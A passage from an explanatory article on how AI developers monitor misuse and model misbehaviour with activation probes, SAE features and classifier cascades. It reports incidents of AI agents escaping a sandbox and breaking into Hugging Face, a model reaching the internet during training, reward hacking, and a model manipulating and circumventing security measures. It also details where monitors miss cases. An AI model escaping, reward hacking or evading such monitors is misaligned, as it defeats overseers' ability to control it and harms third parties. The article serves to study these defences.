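The probe costs so little that the share of prompts sent to Flash, $p$, determines nearly all of the cascade's cost. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its inference cost, which by this formula means sending Flash about 2% of the prompts. Presumably the cascade can beat Flash because the probe and Flash make different mistakes and the probe is most reliable when its score is extreme.

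The probes do little to reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting, and Kramár and colleagues present them as a supplement to other measures, such as examining a user's behaviour as a whole.

### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic, which ran the 2024 bioweapons experiment with SAE features, also chose raw activations for its newer safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In subject, it is the closest successor to the 2024 experiment.

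The previous version of the system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The team first replaced both with an "exchange classifier", a fine-tuned language model that reads the answer together with the prompt. It then put a smaller language model in front, so that the larger one read only suspicious exchanges. Finally, it replaced the smaller model with a linear probe. The table gives the rate at which people trying to break each version found serious weaknesses.

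| System | Computing cost, exchange classifier = 100% | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | About 67% | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 100% | 9 |
| Two language models in sequence | About 19% | 9 |
| Probe first, then probe and language model together | Under 2.5% | Lowest of the four |

The first three rates are based on only 13, 2 and 5 weaknesses, so the differences between them are uncertain. The savings are much clearer, although newer models and more efficient software also contributed to them.

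The two-model system shows why a probe was worth adding. Its first model cost about a third as much as the second but had to read everything, while the second read only about 10% of the traffic. The first model's share of the total cost was therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10} \approx 77\%$$

With a probe, this first stage takes almost no compute, which alone would cut total compute by a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of eight, so the second stage must also have used less compute, perhaps because the probe sent it fewer exchanges.

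Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange usually begins with harmless words. If training told the probe that every token in it was harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The team therefore weighted the training loss towards the tokens that matter most to the verdict. It also averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

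$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A single token with an extremely high score then can't cause the whole exchange to be flagged. With these changes, the probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned language models on a fixed set of jailbreaks. The probes also detected evidence that the language models missed, so the second stage combines the two.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The share of dangerous exchanges that the system catches is harder to measure, but in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found a method that got full answers to all eight test questions.

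The 0.05% "refusal rate" in the paper's abstract comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. This is better evidence than a test on stored datasets, but it doesn't show that this version of the classifier ever blocked a customer.

### OpenAI's first layer

OpenAI uses its probes mainly to monitor its own models rather than its users. The company expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for that test.

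On October 29 OpenAI described a new system with four layers. The first layer, activation probes, uses the least compute. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

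OpenAI is still testing whether the probes recognise kinds of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. It therefore sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the reviewer finds three real problems in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in all. The sample is less useful for very rare problems. If the probes miss $n$ separate cases, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

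$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

For ten missed cases this is about 40%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

Some of the most important activity skips the probes and goes straight to the language-model reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, this applies to frontier reinforcement learning runs (in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by trial and error) and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The article gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, which may mean that they would flag so much of this activity that screening it first would save little.

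When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today also reports a real case from September, in which the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet. Both results are good evidence for the system as a whole but weak evidence about the probes. The September case happened during training, and if the present rules already applied, the probes may have played no part in it.

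OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. That statement covers all four layers, so it doesn't mean that probes run in each setting. Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements that month with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, which will study the monitoring of training runs.

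It is also less certain that OpenAI's probes don't use SAE features than it is for Google's or Anthropic's. "Activation probe" normally means a classifier on raw activations, but it could also refer to an SAE probe. OpenAI has more reason than most to try SAE features, because Tillman and Mossing got good results with them there in 2025. However, their SAE probe pooled features over a whole text, while OpenAI's classifiers inspect every token as the model produces it, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*. Tillman and Mossing also recommended adding a question to the text before probing, which would require extra computation for each new verdict.

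### Goodfire's newer monitors

Goodfire, which helped build Rakuten's SAE detector, reported in October 2026 that its monitors for Kimi K3, an open model, caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. The monitors cost about $185 per million exchanges.

At that price, an operator can afford to check everything, but would need a second check before acting on the flags. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the harmless sessions resembled those in Goodfire's test, there would be about 59 false flags for every correct one. The monitors would be more practical as the first stage of a cascade, since they would send fewer than 6% of sessions to the next stage.

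These monitors probably don't use SAE features either. A month earlier, Goodfire had published research on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the signal is a single direction in the raw activations. The researchers took simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted one average from another:

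$$\mathbf{d} = \text{average of } \mathbf{x} \text{ over cheating examples} \;-\; \text{average of } \mathbf{x} \text{ over honest examples}$$

About the simplest possible probe is the dot product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, which measures how strongly the signal is present in a new activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark, and reports that its probes detected cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning.

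To learn what the direction meant, the researchers also searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another described a program that passed its test by hiding information in images. People name SAE features in much the same way, so a developer can get a readable description of one useful direction without training an SAE. But the description applies to the direction as a whole and might not expose a smaller spurious pattern mixed into it. In Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, a separate formatting feature exposed such a pattern.

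By then Goodfire had also deprecated its SAE demo and the demo's programming interface, according to a February 2026 note at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The 2024 demo let people explore and steer a small Llama model. Its age may explain why Goodfire retired it, and the note doesn't imply that Rakuten has stopped using its detector. Still, together with Myra Deng's remark that raw activations often did better in Goodfire's own tests, the retirement suggests that the company now treats SAEs as one tool among several.

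### Looking for problems nobody has named

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so its developer must already know what to look for. This is less of a problem when looking for bioweapons content than when looking for new kinds of misbehaviour by an AI agent. Anthropic has used SAE features to look for such misbehaviour.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's training. The search flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%, and it found episodes of manipulation and getting around security measures. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

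This is probably the clearest case of a frontier company using SAE features to monitor a model. Unlike Rakuten's detector, it uses no classifier trained on labels, and it flags the top 1% of transcripts for each feature whether or not anything is wrong. With ten unrelated features, it would flag almost 10% of all transcripts. That is acceptable for researchers deciding what to read next, but it would work poorly as an alarm for user traffic.

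Anthropic has since developed a tool that produces sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, $V$, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and writes a description of it. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the difference between the two vectors as small as possible:

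$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x})) \rVert$$

An SAE has a similar goal, but somebody must label its features afterwards. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs taught the company a great deal but that their outputs are still complex and need interpretation. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, for example by revealing cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

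Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that, by December 2026, tools that translate activations into text had become the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. He explains that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's words could miss such thinking.

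Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One possible weakness is that training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative over training, and checked their main audit findings with other methods.

The method also requires a lot of compute. The model that writes the descriptions starts out as a copy of the monitored model, so writing 100 tokens about every token that the monitored model produces would take roughly 100 times as much text generation as the original answer. An operator would have to reserve the method for selected tokens or suspicious cases, or find a version that needs less compute.

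### Why most of them left out the SAE

Accuracy is one likely reason the companies didn't use SAEs. The Google and Anthropic teams didn't overlook the method, since both included people who knew it well. Joshua Engels co-wrote the broad comparison on 113 datasets and then worked on the Gemini probes, as did Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent. Hoagy Cunningham, one of two lead authors on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had co-written one of the first papers on SAEs for language models.

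The choice of probes for Gemini partly reflects results covered in earlier sections, so it is not fully independent evidence. Kramár and colleagues compared several kinds of probe with prompted language models but did not test an SAE probe. The choice therefore shows what an informed team expected to work, and doesn't add a new measurement of SAE features against raw activations. The priorities of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards solving practical problems directly.

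The computation an SAE requires is probably a minor reason. Computing all of an SAE's $F$ features takes about $F$ times as many multiplications as running a linear probe on the same vector, or about 33,000 times as many for Rakuten's SAE. But with a ReLU or JumpReLU design, the operator needs to compute only the features with nonzero weights in the classifier. Computing a few hundred features takes very little computation compared with running the language model.

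Building and maintaining the SAE is a bigger obstacle. Its features fit the activations of one model, so a company that releases a new model every few months would need a new SAE each time and would have to check that the features it relied on still existed. A dense probe also needs retraining, but only on the labelled examples. Collecting enough activations for an SAE is hard with the largest models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes this difficulty for a trillion-parameter model, whose complicated architecture adds to the problem of size.

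SAE probes are harder to run on several layers than on one. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, notes that Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model, while Google's read one. Matching Anthropic's probes would take an SAE for each layer, or a more complicated SAE that covers them all.

Rakuten largely avoids this problem because its detector reads the activations of a separate Llama model, which can stay the same when Rakuten changes the model that answers its customers. The same SAE can therefore be used for years. Google and Anthropic read the activations of their main models, so they have to update their detectors for every new version.

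The large companies can also produce many labelled examples of the dangers they care about most. Anthropic trained its earlier jailbreak classifiers on synthetic data written to follow a list of rules, and Google could add multi-turn conversations when single prompts proved too narrow. If features help mainly when labels are noisy, as Deng's account suggests, these companies have less to gain from using features than Rakuten did.

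This section covers only systems that companies have chosen to describe. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of a misuse monitor private, and they may never consider a small internal classifier worth a paper. Anthropic described its search with SAE features in a system card for a new model, and other companies may have similar tools they have never mentioned.
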